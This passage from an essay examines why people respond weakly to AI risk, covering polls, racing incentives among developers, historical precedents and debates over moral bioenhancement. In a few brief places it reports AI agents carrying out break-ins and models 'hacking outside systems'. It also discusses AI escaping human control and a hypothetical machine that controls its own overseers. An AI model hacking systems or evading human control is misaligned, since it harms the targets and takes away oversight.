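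Podcast guests are not a random sample of specialists, and the arguments people make in public may not be the reasons they hold their views. Still, the finding explains why the dispute lasts. Both sides can agree that an AI agent carried out a break-in but disagree about whether it shows a flaw that engineers will fix or an early sign of worse to come.

People can identify some errors without knowing the true risk. Some of Coleman and colleagues' participants held beliefs that contradicted each other. People can also rely on a false report, such as the exaggerated story about GPT-4 and the hired worker, or base a belief on something unrelated to the danger. If liberals became more worried because of who was in government, then at least some people on one side or the other have an opinion that does not follow the evidence, even though nobody can say which side is closer to the truth.

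Specialists' estimates also show error, because probabilities of 99 per cent and nearly zero cannot both be reasonable conclusions from the same evidence. At least some specialists must be badly wrong. Evolved psychology need not be the cause, since experts with any evolutionary history would disagree about an unprecedented event if they relied on different theories of it. Premise (3) is probably true of many people in the sense that their beliefs are unreliable. The argument for enhancement also requires that they err on the side of calm, which the evidence does not show.

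### An hour of argument at Harvard

If people's psychology kept them from grasping AI risk, explaining the risk should have little effect. Kestin and Soares tested the effect of an explanation at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised objections for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, people chose a range for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming companies developed AI largely unimpeded.

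About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys in a way the researchers could match. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their answer, six lowered it, and the rest did not change it. The effect depended on how much they already knew:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
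| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert (by their own description) | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The 60 per cent of newcomers was nine people, and the 20 per cent of experts was two. The newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

The audience was unusual because its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median estimate was around 50 per cent before the talk, ten times the median among the researchers surveyed in 2023. People who thought the idea absurd mostly did not attend. Forty people who answered the first survey had no matching second one, so the results omit any of them who left unimpressed. Those who stayed may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the poll was anonymous. There was no comparison group, and the speaker was one of the paper's two authors.

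With those reservations, the study is mild evidence that an ordinary argument can change what people believe about an unprecedented danger, but not that the change brought them closer to the truth. A good speaker on the other side might have moved the same nine people the opposite way. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to weigh the objections, such as the idea that language models may understand human values because they learned from human writing. It is just as likely that the experts had already heard the arguments. Newcomers who become much more confident after an hour are open to persuasion, which gives an advantage to whoever speaks to them first.

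### Concern and priority

Polls that ask only about AI don't measure its salience, which is how readily an issue comes to mind and how much weight people give it against other issues. In July 2023, 70 per cent of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Neither these voters nor the people in Coleman and colleagues' studies who said the same about extinction in general had to give anything up to agree.

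The American elections of November 2026 came less than two months after the researchers' warnings, but voters were more concerned about other issues. In a poll reported in PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, leaving roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues, including AI. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) lists the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran as the leading concerns in Gallup's poll. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes another survey that included AI, in which the economy and living costs came well ahead of it.

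The warnings about AI do not seem to have displaced older worries. Inflation had been Americans' most important issue for four years, and in October its importance reached a new high, according to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026). People can be more worried about AI than before and still rank it low, because they have also become more worried about prices.

A low rank for AI need not be a mistake, because prices affect people every week and an issue can decide a vote only if the candidates differ on it. But the contrast with the 73 per cent is large, and it fits the explanation that AI frightens people mainly when somebody brings it up. It also fits the second form of premise (3), in which people recognise a danger but do not act on it, better than the form in which they fail to see it.

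People do react strongly to AI when it takes a visible form. EconoTimes mentions a separate poll in which 72 per cent opposed an AI data centre in their own community. A data centre is a large building with an identifiable owner and location, and opposition to it may have more to do with electricity bills than with human survival.

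## Why concern may not lead to collective action

People who see a danger clearly may still do nothing about it, because acting alone would put them at a serious disadvantage and achieve little. Many employees of AI companies think their employers are in this position. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI could soon improve faster than people can understand or control it. The statement says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories include industry leaders who recognize the risk, such as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

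Weak action on AI risk may reflect a collective action problem, in which each party does better by not cooperating even though all would do better if everyone cooperated. If this is the main obstacle, even people whose minds were perfectly suited to modern technology would respond weakly.

### Two developers

Suppose two AI developers each decide whether to wait for better safety methods or race ahead. The table shows one developer's payoff for each combination of choices.

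| Choice | Other waits | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Suppose two AI developers each choose whether to race or wait. Racing earns a developer 4 instead of 3 if the other waits, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Racing is better either way, so both race without having misjudged anything, and they get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by waiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

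Now suppose both come to fear that racing could cause a catastrophe, which cuts the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2. Each developer now does better to wait if the other waits, since it gets 3 instead of 2, but still does better to race if the other races. A developer that thinks the other will wait with probability p expects 3p from waiting and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing, so waiting is better only if p is above one half. Better risk perception has made cooperation possible, but each developer still has to trust the other. Trust is harder with more developers. If a developer has five rivals that decide independently, and is 85 per cent sure that each will wait, the chance that all five wait is only about 44 per cent.

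A catastrophe would also hurt a developer that waited, but counting this harm doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the danger from a race lowers each developer's payoff by 2 points, whether one or both of them race. If its rival races, a developer gets −2 by waiting and −1 by racing, so racing is better. Waiting would be better only if joining the race added more than 1 point of danger. Each developer's choice therefore depends on how much danger its own racing adds, not just on how dangerous the race is. A developer that expects its rivals to build the technology anyway, or thinks it is more careful than they are, may race even if it is very frightened.

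Promises do little to create the missing trust. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that in some games of this kind, players want the other side to cooperate whatever they plan to do themselves. Here, a developer that waits gets 3 if the other waits and 0 if the other races, while a developer that races gets 2 if the other waits and 1 if the other races. Since a developer gains from the other's waiting in either case, it would promise to wait whether or not it meant to keep the promise.

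### Cooperation in small groups

People evolved ways of dealing with such problems, but these work best among people who know each other. Suppose the developers play the game repeatedly, without the fear of catastrophe, and after each round there is a probability q of another. Each waits until the other races, then races in every later round. A developer who always waits gets 3 a round, while one who races first gets 4 in that round and 1 in every later round. Waiting has at least as high an expected total if 3/(1 − q) ≥ 4 + q/(1 − q), which simplifies to q ≥ 1/3.

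Members of a foraging band met almost every day and learned through gossip who had cheated. AI developers also deal with each other repeatedly. But if the first to build a self-improving system could gain a permanent lead, developers may treat the race to build one as their last interaction that matters, in which case the threat of later retaliation will not deter them from cheating.

People also punish cheats at their own expense. In 2002, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter reported experiments in which students in groups of four could put money into a shared project. Each contribution benefited the group as a whole but cost the contributor more than it returned to them. The groups changed every round, so nobody could gain by building a reputation. Contributions fell over time when students could not punish each other, and rose when they could pay to fine those who gave little. The result is encouraging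 because the students were strangers, but they could see exactly what each member had contributed. AI developers mostly cannot see what happens in each other's laboratories, and moral enhancement would not change that, even if it reduced the temptation to free-ride.

Loyalty helps people cooperate within a group but can hinder cooperation between groups. In 2003, Tim Wildschut and colleagues pooled experiments in which players could cooperate or compete, and found that groups competed considerably more than individuals did. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. Someone could hold this view out of loyalty to their country or out of well-founded fear of what such governments would do with the technology. Either way, they will find it harder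 to trust an authoritarian state such as China to wait.

### The bystander effect

People are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, which is known as the bystander effect. In 1968, Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires while smoke seeped into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke. In groups of three, somebody reported it only 38 per cent of the time. If each member had been as likely to act as a student alone, the figure would have been about 98 per cent (1 − 0.25^3). The students seem to have taken each other's calm as a sign that nothing was wrong.

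In another of their experiments, students heard someone having a seizure over an intercom. Before the seizure ended, 85 per cent of those who thought nobody else could hear went for help, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others could. These students knew it was an emergency, so they probably held back because they felt less responsible.

Bystanders help more often in real emergencies. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 91 per cent of them, and victims were more likely to get help when more people were there. Peter Fischer and colleagues pooled earlier studies in 2011 and found that the presence of others did less to discourage helping in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because people recognise these more quickly.

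The danger from AI is ambiguous, like smoke from an unknown source, and so is harder to recognize than a street fight. A worried engineer who sees hundreds of colleagues working as usual may conclude that they aren't worried. A joint statement can help by showing that colleagues are worried too. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, which he said "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate.

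Incentives may partly explain even the bystander effect. If one helper is enough and helping is a burden, everyone would rather somebody else did it. In 1985, the sociologist Andreas Diekmann worked out what perfectly rational people would do. Suppose the burden of helping is a quarter as large as the benefit each person gets from seeing the victim saved. If each person helps with the same probability, set so that nobody could do better by changing their own choice, the chance that nobody helps is 6 per cent with two people and 18 per cent with five. The security footage does not fit this prediction, since victims in it were more likely to get help in larger crowds.

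### Developers with a reason to continue

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence less strictly when it supports a conclusion one wants to reach. People who do it believe the conclusion, so they are not lying. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues demonstrated this in 1995 with students who negotiated a settlement in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Before negotiating, the students guessed what a real judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. When they knew their side before reading the case, the plaintiffs guessed about $18,600 more than the defendants, and 28 per cent of the pairs failed to settle. When they learned their side only after reading it, the gap was about $6,900, and 6 per cent of the pairs failed to settle.

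AI developers know where their interests lie, and they have a great deal at stake. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Despite this financial stake, the company's leaked prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

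Motivated reasoning is more likely to affect a developer's view of how much danger its own work adds. Amodei argues that developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and that a careful leading company draws its rivals into a "Race to the Top" on safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei "has to take this position", because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. The belief could still be true even though it is convenient for Anthropic.

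Amodei offers some evidence that Anthropic's presence makes the race safer. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then usually become much more interested in that practice. In the two-developer game, a reputation for caution would raise the payoff of waiting while the other developer races. If that payoff rose from 0 to more than 1, and fear of catastrophe had already cut the lone racer's payoff to 2, waiting would be the best choice whatever the rival did. But Amodei gives no figures for the effect on recruitment, and he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Whether Anthropic makes the race safer depends on whether its influence on other companies' practices outweighs that acceleration, and Anthropic is badly placed to judge this because it has $81 billion of new money from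 investors.

### The delay and the statement

Events in late 2026 offer a rough test of the psychological and incentive-based accounts. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps for slowing AI development: each company would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would coordinate, and their governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. Its evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Altman said within a day that OpenAI would do the same.

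On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on AI safety at the White House. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it created no legally binding rules. According to Basu, the New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

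The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to be the first to build it, and calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the organisers also complained that in February Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

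Less than two weeks later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model in research to make later ones more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

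Failure to perceive the danger explains very little of the AI race, since the people running it had publicly warned about the danger. Incentives explain more. A company that promises to pause whatever others do gains nothing if they keep racing, so it has a reason to break the promise. Offering to slow down if others do is safer, and in September Altman told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down, "potentially alongside other labs", according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would not delay on its own, so incentives of this kind can't explain why a company would delay alone.

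The six-week pretraining pause may have required little sacrifice. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the pause will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since other research continues, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Both could be right, because a company that releases a model late can lose customers without its research slowing much. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would cause a longer delay, postponing full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout.

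Anthropic also had selfish reasons to delay. Stolen weights would hurt the company, and a reputation for caution is worth more just after a public attack on it. The timing doesn't show that the statement caused the delay, which Amodei attributes to a higher safety standard. Sincere concern would produce the same behaviour, so an outsider can't easily tell these motives apart.

The psychological account better explains what developers believe about themselves. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, described the danger as "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". He is alleging motivated reasoning, which would explain why several companies can each be confident that the race is safer with them in front, even though they cannot all be right. But critics have interests too, and some of the statement's signatories run other AI companies.

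The statement resembles the way small groups punish cheats. It says Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as a safety company. Holding companies to their promises can support cooperation. But if companies that make no promises escape criticism, the safest course for other companies is to make none.

A binding limit on all developers would better test why they don't slow down. If competition stops them, they should welcome the limit, whereas motivated reasoning would lead them to find fault with any limit that hurt their business. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that, hours after Amodei announced the delay, Altman called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people. Supporting a limit is easy before anyone has specified it, so companies' responses when legislators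 propose an exact figure will be more informative.

### Ozone, smallpox and nuclear weapons

Unenhanced people have already managed large dangers, which challenges premise (4), that education, law and institutions cannot correct human failings in time. The best example is the protection of the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the layer. The danger was invisible, global and mostly in the future. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and later strengthened it into a near-total ban on CFCs. Scientists expect the layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

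Governments had unusually good incentives to cooperate. American officials estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country acted. Cutting was the country's best choice whatever others did, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a later fund helped poorer members pay. When emissions of one banned gas rose unexpectedly in the 2010s, scientists detected the increase in the air and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell.

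DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, shows that motivated reasoning need not last. In early March 1988, its chairman told American senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Later that month, after a major scientific review, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. It was developing substitutes to sell, which made the evidence easier to accept.

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign during the Cold War. Eradication resembles the two-developer game after fear has changed the payoffs, because each country gains most from eradicating the disease if all the others do too. Health workers could check progress easily, since smallpox causes an obvious rash and infects only people. But smallpox is a weaker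 test of premise (4) than ozone depletion, because it was an ancient disease with visible symptoms.

Nuclear arms control has had more mixed results. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000. Countries can count each other's missile silos by satellite, and a 1987 treaty that abolished an entire class of American and Soviet missiles let each side inspect the other's bases. However, much of the reduction came after the Cold War ended, and the 1987 treaty collapsed in 2019. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026. Luck also helped prevent nuclear war, as Petrov's false alarm shows.

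Governments have also failed to act together, even after signing treaties. They agreed to limit climate change in 1992, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about two-thirds higher in 2024 than in that year. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no system of inspection, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop such weapons.

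Persson and Savulescu trace weak climate policy to moral psychology, but the same generation of leaders, with the same evolved minds, banned CFCs. Something that was the same in both cases cannot by itself explain why one succeeded and the other did not. Psychology may still have contributed, because the ozone hole gave people a vivid image and a fear of cancer, while carbon dioxide offered nothing so simple. The cases also differed in more practical ways:

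| Danger | Cheap substitute or remedy | Easy to verify | Few decision-makers | Visible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smallpox | Yes, a vaccine | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Climate change | Only recently | Mostly | No | Slow to appear |
| Advanced AI | No | Partly | Yes, for now | Little so far |

Advanced AI has no cheap substitute, because the abilities that make it dangerous are also the ones customers want. Few companies can build the most capable systems, which makes collective action easier, but Amodei estimates that Chinese developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. Lifland thinks safety requires many years of slowdown, far more than this lead allows, and concludes that an agreement with China is probably necessary. Amodei also worries that people will dismiss the summer's break-ins because nobody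 was hurt.

Verification is the hardest of the four to assess. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had successfully shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation water for generations. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes Törbel, a Swiss village with a rule from 1517 that nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The rule worked partly because anybody could count the cows. Ostrom's conditions for lasting success include clear limits on who may use the resource, monitoring, penalties that start small and grow, and a government that lets users make their own rules.

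AI governance meets some of these conditions. Embedded evaluators provide monitoring, but the White House accord has no legal penalties, and no Chinese company signed it. Competition law may also prevent American companies from agreeing to slow down, which is why Amodei asked for a narrow exemption. Constantin points out that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

The choice of rule also matters. Amodei would let the government block models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities, while Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. The cap is closer to the rule in Törbel because inspectors can count chips, though they would also need to know what companies use them for. Experts will keep disagreeing about whether a model is safe enough. But Ostrom's villagers could survive a bad season and adjust their rules, and the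 developers of a dangerous AI system might not have a chance to correct their mistakes.

The best defence of premise (4) therefore depends on the words "in time". Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the treaty, and 42 between the first atomic bomb and the treaty that abolished a class of missiles. If the shortest forecasts of AI progress are right, governments have perhaps two years. But they already have inspections, trade penalties and shared funds to draw on. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, 14 years after the first Soviet nuclear test and only after the Cuban missile crisis had nearly led to war. The White House has already taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, before any comparable crisis.

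## The case for and against moral enhancement

Treaties and inspections need voters who will accept them and officials who will carry them out. Persson and Savulescu doubt that people as they are care enough about strangers to do this, and they hope that medicine could help. Their case has five steps:

1. It is easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Science puts the means of doing great harm into more and more hands.
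3. In a large population, a few people will want to misuse those means.
4. Altruism and the sense of justice, which hold people back from doing harm, have a biological basis.
5. Researchers should therefore look for biomedical ways to strengthen these dispositions, alongside education.

Persson and Savulescu most fear Ultimate Harm, the permanent end of worthwhile life on Earth. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, rejected nearly all of their case for moral enhancement.

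### Harming and benefiting

Persson and Savulescu think it is easier to harm people than to help them, and give the example of a driver who steers into a crowd. Their explanation is that a life depends on countless conditions, and removing any one of them ends it. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if one card is removed. A driver who kills a pedestrian takes away everything good that the rest of the pedestrian's life would have held. A passer-by who pulls the pedestrian clear can claim only part of the credit for that future, because it also depends on food, doctors and many other people.

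Harris replies that someone who raises the alarm in a burning school can save hundreds of children in minutes. Persson and Savulescu answer that such chances arise only when many lives are already in danger and a person happens to be in the right place. They grant that most people in rich countries could save about 1,350 lives over a lifetime by giving to the best charities. But this is possible only because the world is so unequal and other people have already built the charities.

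They are right about opportunities, but outcomes also depend on how many people take them. Hardly any drivers steer into crowds, while millions of people go to work every day to keep others alive. The difference between harming and benefiting matters most for Ultimate Harm, because one success is enough to cause it and so protection has to work every year. If the chance of Ultimate Harm were 1 in 1,000 each year, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving for 1,000 years.

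This supports doing something about the few who would misuse powerful technology, but it doesn't show that the remedy must be to improve people's morals. Suppose a million people could each cause a catastrophe with an AI system, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any year. Somebody would try in about 63 per cent of years. If a treatment made everyone half as likely to try, the figure would fall to 39 per cent. Halving the number of people with access to the system would have the same effect. Persson and Savulescu see almost no chance of reducing humanity's destructive power, so they propose changing people's motives instead. Their pessimism is only partly justified for AI, because a company can refuse access to a model that runs on its own computers but can't take back one that people have downloaded.

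### A biological basis for kindness

Persson and Savulescu cite research on twins as evidence that the sense of justice is partly biological. In 2007, Björn Wallace and colleagues studied how Swedish twins responded to unfair offers of money, and attributed more than 40 per cent of the variation in their responses to genes. Persson and Savulescu also argue that women are on average more altruistic than men, and that medicine might make men more like women in this respect. But parents and schools treat girls and boys differently, so a difference in altruism is weak evidence of a biological cause.

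Genetic influence on a trait does not show that only biological interventions can change it. Genes explain most of the variation in height within a rich country, yet the average height of South Korean women rose by about 20 centimetres over the twentieth century, mainly because they ate better and were ill less often. Genetic influence also does not show that a drug would work. Alcohol can change how kind people are, so biology clearly affects kindness, but a useful treatment would have to make people kinder to the right people, and for longer than a few hours.

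### What drugs have done so far

Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and in bonding between parents and infants, has attracted the most interest. In 2005, Michael Kosfeld and colleagues gave 58 men a nasal spray of either oxytocin or a placebo. The men could then hand money to a stranger, who received three times the amount and chose how much to return. Thirteen of the 29 men on oxytocin handed over everything, compared with 6 of the 29 on the placebo.

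Later research did not support the finding. In 2015, Gideon Nave and colleagues pooled later attempts and found no reliable effect on trust. In 2020, Carolyn Declerck and colleagues, including one of the original researchers, ran a much larger replication with 677 participants and also found no overall effect.

Oxytocin may also lead people to favour their own group over outsiders. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported in 2010 that it made men give more to their own small group and less willing to cooperate with a rival group that could seriously hurt their side. Each experiment had between 49 and 77 participants. When Marinus van IJzendoorn and Marian Bakermans-Kranenburg pooled such studies in 2012, oxytocin increased trust within groups (317 people) but did not significantly change trust in outsiders (505 people). *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* raises the same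 concern about stimulating the brain electrically or magnetically, since more empathy might lead people to retaliate more harshly against outsiders.

Persson and Savulescu (2019), in *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement*, accept that oxytocin's benefits tend to stay within the group. They think people would need to combine such a drug with reasoning about why race and sex are morally irrelevant. A 2017 experiment by Nina Marsh and colleagues gives this some support. They asked Germans to divide money between themselves and people in need, some of them refugees. Oxytocin alone did not make participants who were hostile to migrants more generous, but when these participants also learned how much others had given, they gave up to 74 per cent more to refugees. The study had only 183 participants, and given how the finding about trust fared, somebody should repeat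 it before anyone relies on it.

Drugs that raise serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, seem to make people more reluctant to cause harm. Molly Crockett and colleagues (2015) let volunteers earn money by accepting electric shocks for themselves or for an anonymous stranger. People on a placebo gave up about 44 pence per shock to spare the stranger and 35 to spare themselves. People given a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant, gave up about 73 and 60 pence. This is a large effect for one pill, in a study of 89 people. But volunteers valued the stranger's pain at about 1.26 times their own on the placebo and 1.22 times on citalopram. The drug therefore made them dislike pain more without making them care more about others relative to themselves.

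The best evidence that a drug can improve conduct outside the laboratory comes from treatment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Paul Lichtenstein and colleagues (2012) studied 25,656 Swedish patients, comparing each patient's time on medication with their time off it. Men's crime rate was 32 per cent lower while they took medication, and women's was 41 per cent lower. Comparing people with themselves rules out many alternative explanations, but patients may have started treatment when their lives were improving anyway. The drugs probably helped by making people less impulsive, which would do little to stop someone who had planned a catastrophe for months.

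Psychedelics are the newest candidates. In 2017, Thomas Pokorny and colleagues gave psilocybin, the active substance in magic mushrooms, to 32 healthy people. They felt more empathy with people in photographs, but their answers to moral dilemmas did not change. In a later trial with 51 depressed patients, Johannes Jungwirth and colleagues found that some of the increase in empathy lasted at least two weeks. Participants in such trials can usually tell whether they have taken the drug, so their expectations may account for part of the effect. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, a plan for a review of the ethical arguments, notes that people also disagree about what moral improvement would be.

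These effects are far from concern for distant strangers. The experiments mostly measured how people handled small sums of money or felt about a face on a screen, usually within hours of a single dose. They did not test whether anyone became more willing to pay higher taxes to benefit people in 2100, or to delay a profitable AI system.

Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry* (2013), doubts that even a stronger effect would make people more moral. He thinks a morally better person is one who responds to the right reasons, so it isn't enough that whisky can give someone the courage to do the right thing or that ecstasy can fill people with love. On his view, a drug would have to make us love only what deserves it. Persson and Savulescu reply in a later article that they want people to feel more sympathy in response to reasons for it. This answers the objection in principle, but no drug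 tested so far is that selective.

### Whether moral concern is fixed

Even a good drug would be unnecessary if better conditions could widen people's concern, as Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue they can in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They compare people to water fleas, some species of which grow armour only where predators are common. They think people likewise develop a narrow, hostile morality when they meet signs of danger from outsiders, such as disease, scarcity or frightening stories about a neighbouring people. In safe and prosperous societies, the same evolved psychology allows a much wider morality.

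They also find a gap in Persson and Savulescu's reasoning. A trait that is an adaptation, or that appears in every society, is not necessarily hard to change. Whether we can change it depends on how it develops in people now. If scientists fully understood that development, knowing how the trait evolved would tell them nothing more about whether it can be changed. Evolutionary history is therefore only a clue to how changeable people are, and it can mislead.

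There is quite strong historical evidence that voters and politicians can make sacrifices for strangers without any change in their biology. Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807 and then spent decades suppressing other countries' trade, at a cost that Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape put at about 1.8 per cent of national income a year for 60 years. Most of the people who benefited lived on another continent.

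In their 2019 reply, Persson and Savulescu argue that people can stop being hostile to outsiders without becoming concerned for them. People who no longer fear their neighbours may trade with them for profit and care nothing about those who have nothing to sell, and future generations cannot offer us anything. Persson and Savulescu add that hostility can lie dormant and return, as it did in the genocides of the twentieth century. They also argue that if altruism and hostility to outsiders are "two sides of the same adaptive coin", as Buchanan and Powell claim, it is hard to see how concern could ever spread to everybody.

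The point about future generations is a good one, because trade and safety give people no obvious reason to care about them. But the reply also weakens the case for drugs. Persson and Savulescu now say that moral attitudes are more open to reasoning than Buchanan and Powell think, and the more open they are, the less anyone needs biology to change them. Persson and Savulescu still think biomedical means may be necessary for people who barely respond to reasons, especially psychopaths, and that it is too early to judge treatments that hardly anyone has studied. Buchanan and Powell would give research on such treatments a low priority, because courts, markets and elections have already reduced favouritism and violence, while no biomedical treatment has solved a comparable social problem.

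### The freedom to do wrong

Harris's deepest objection is about freedom. He takes the phrase "free to fall" from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God explains that he made people able both to resist temptation and to give in to it. Harris thinks good conduct has no moral worth without that choice ("There is no virtue in doing what you must"), and he hopes he would choose freedom over survival.

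Persson and Savulescu argue that moral enhancement need not take away freedom, whichever of two views of freedom is right. If people can be free even though earlier causes fully determine their choices, then someone whose kindness comes partly from a drug is as free as someone born kind. If freedom requires that nothing fully determines a choice, then the drug cannot fully determine it either. The second argument is too hasty, because a powerful enough drug might destroy that kind of freedom.

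A more modest reply works better. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* considers a treatment that only weakens the temptation to act against one's own sincere judgement. A person who wants to keep a promise and finds it easier after treatment has arguably gained control. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, adds that Harris still has to explain why the freedom to do wrong is worth more than the good conduct we would give up to keep it. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes the philosopher David DeGrazia, who thinks good behaviour is extremely important regardless of how free it is.

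In 2012, Savulescu and Persson imagined a computer, the God Machine, that monitors every human mind and can alter a thought within nanoseconds without the person noticing. It intervenes only when someone is about to choose an atrocity such as murder or torture, and leaves people free to commit petty theft or cheat on their taxes. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, do not count this as moral enhancement, because it blocks bad choices without improving anyone's motives. They use the thought experiment to ask how much the freedom to commit atrocities is worth. Someone who never considers committing one would make every decision as before, like a person who happily stays in a room without knowing that the door is locked.

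Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, replies with the case of a person whose passport the government has secretly cancelled. That person has lost something even if they never try to travel. This seems right, but a murder victim loses far more, and few people would bring murder back to restore a freedom they never meant to use.

Sparrow's objection is harder to answer because it concerns power. He borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave is still not free, because the master could interfere at any time. Since a machine that can remove the desire to kill can also remove any other desire, everyone under the God Machine would be in the slave's position, including people with no wish to do wrong.

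Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the machine, but the assembly would not be fully in charge. Some acts, such as torturing innocent people, would stay on the forbidden list forever, and the machine would alter the minds of members who were about to remove them. Humans would lose control by design, because the machine would control the people who were supposed to control it. Harris imagines the machine persuading itself that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and engineering children without them. The assembly could correct this only if the machine let it. Persson and Savulescu do not expect anyone to build the machine, but they ask whether there is any rational basis for disliking the idea. One such basis is the danger that the machine would make an error nobody could reverse.

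### Flawed people as designers

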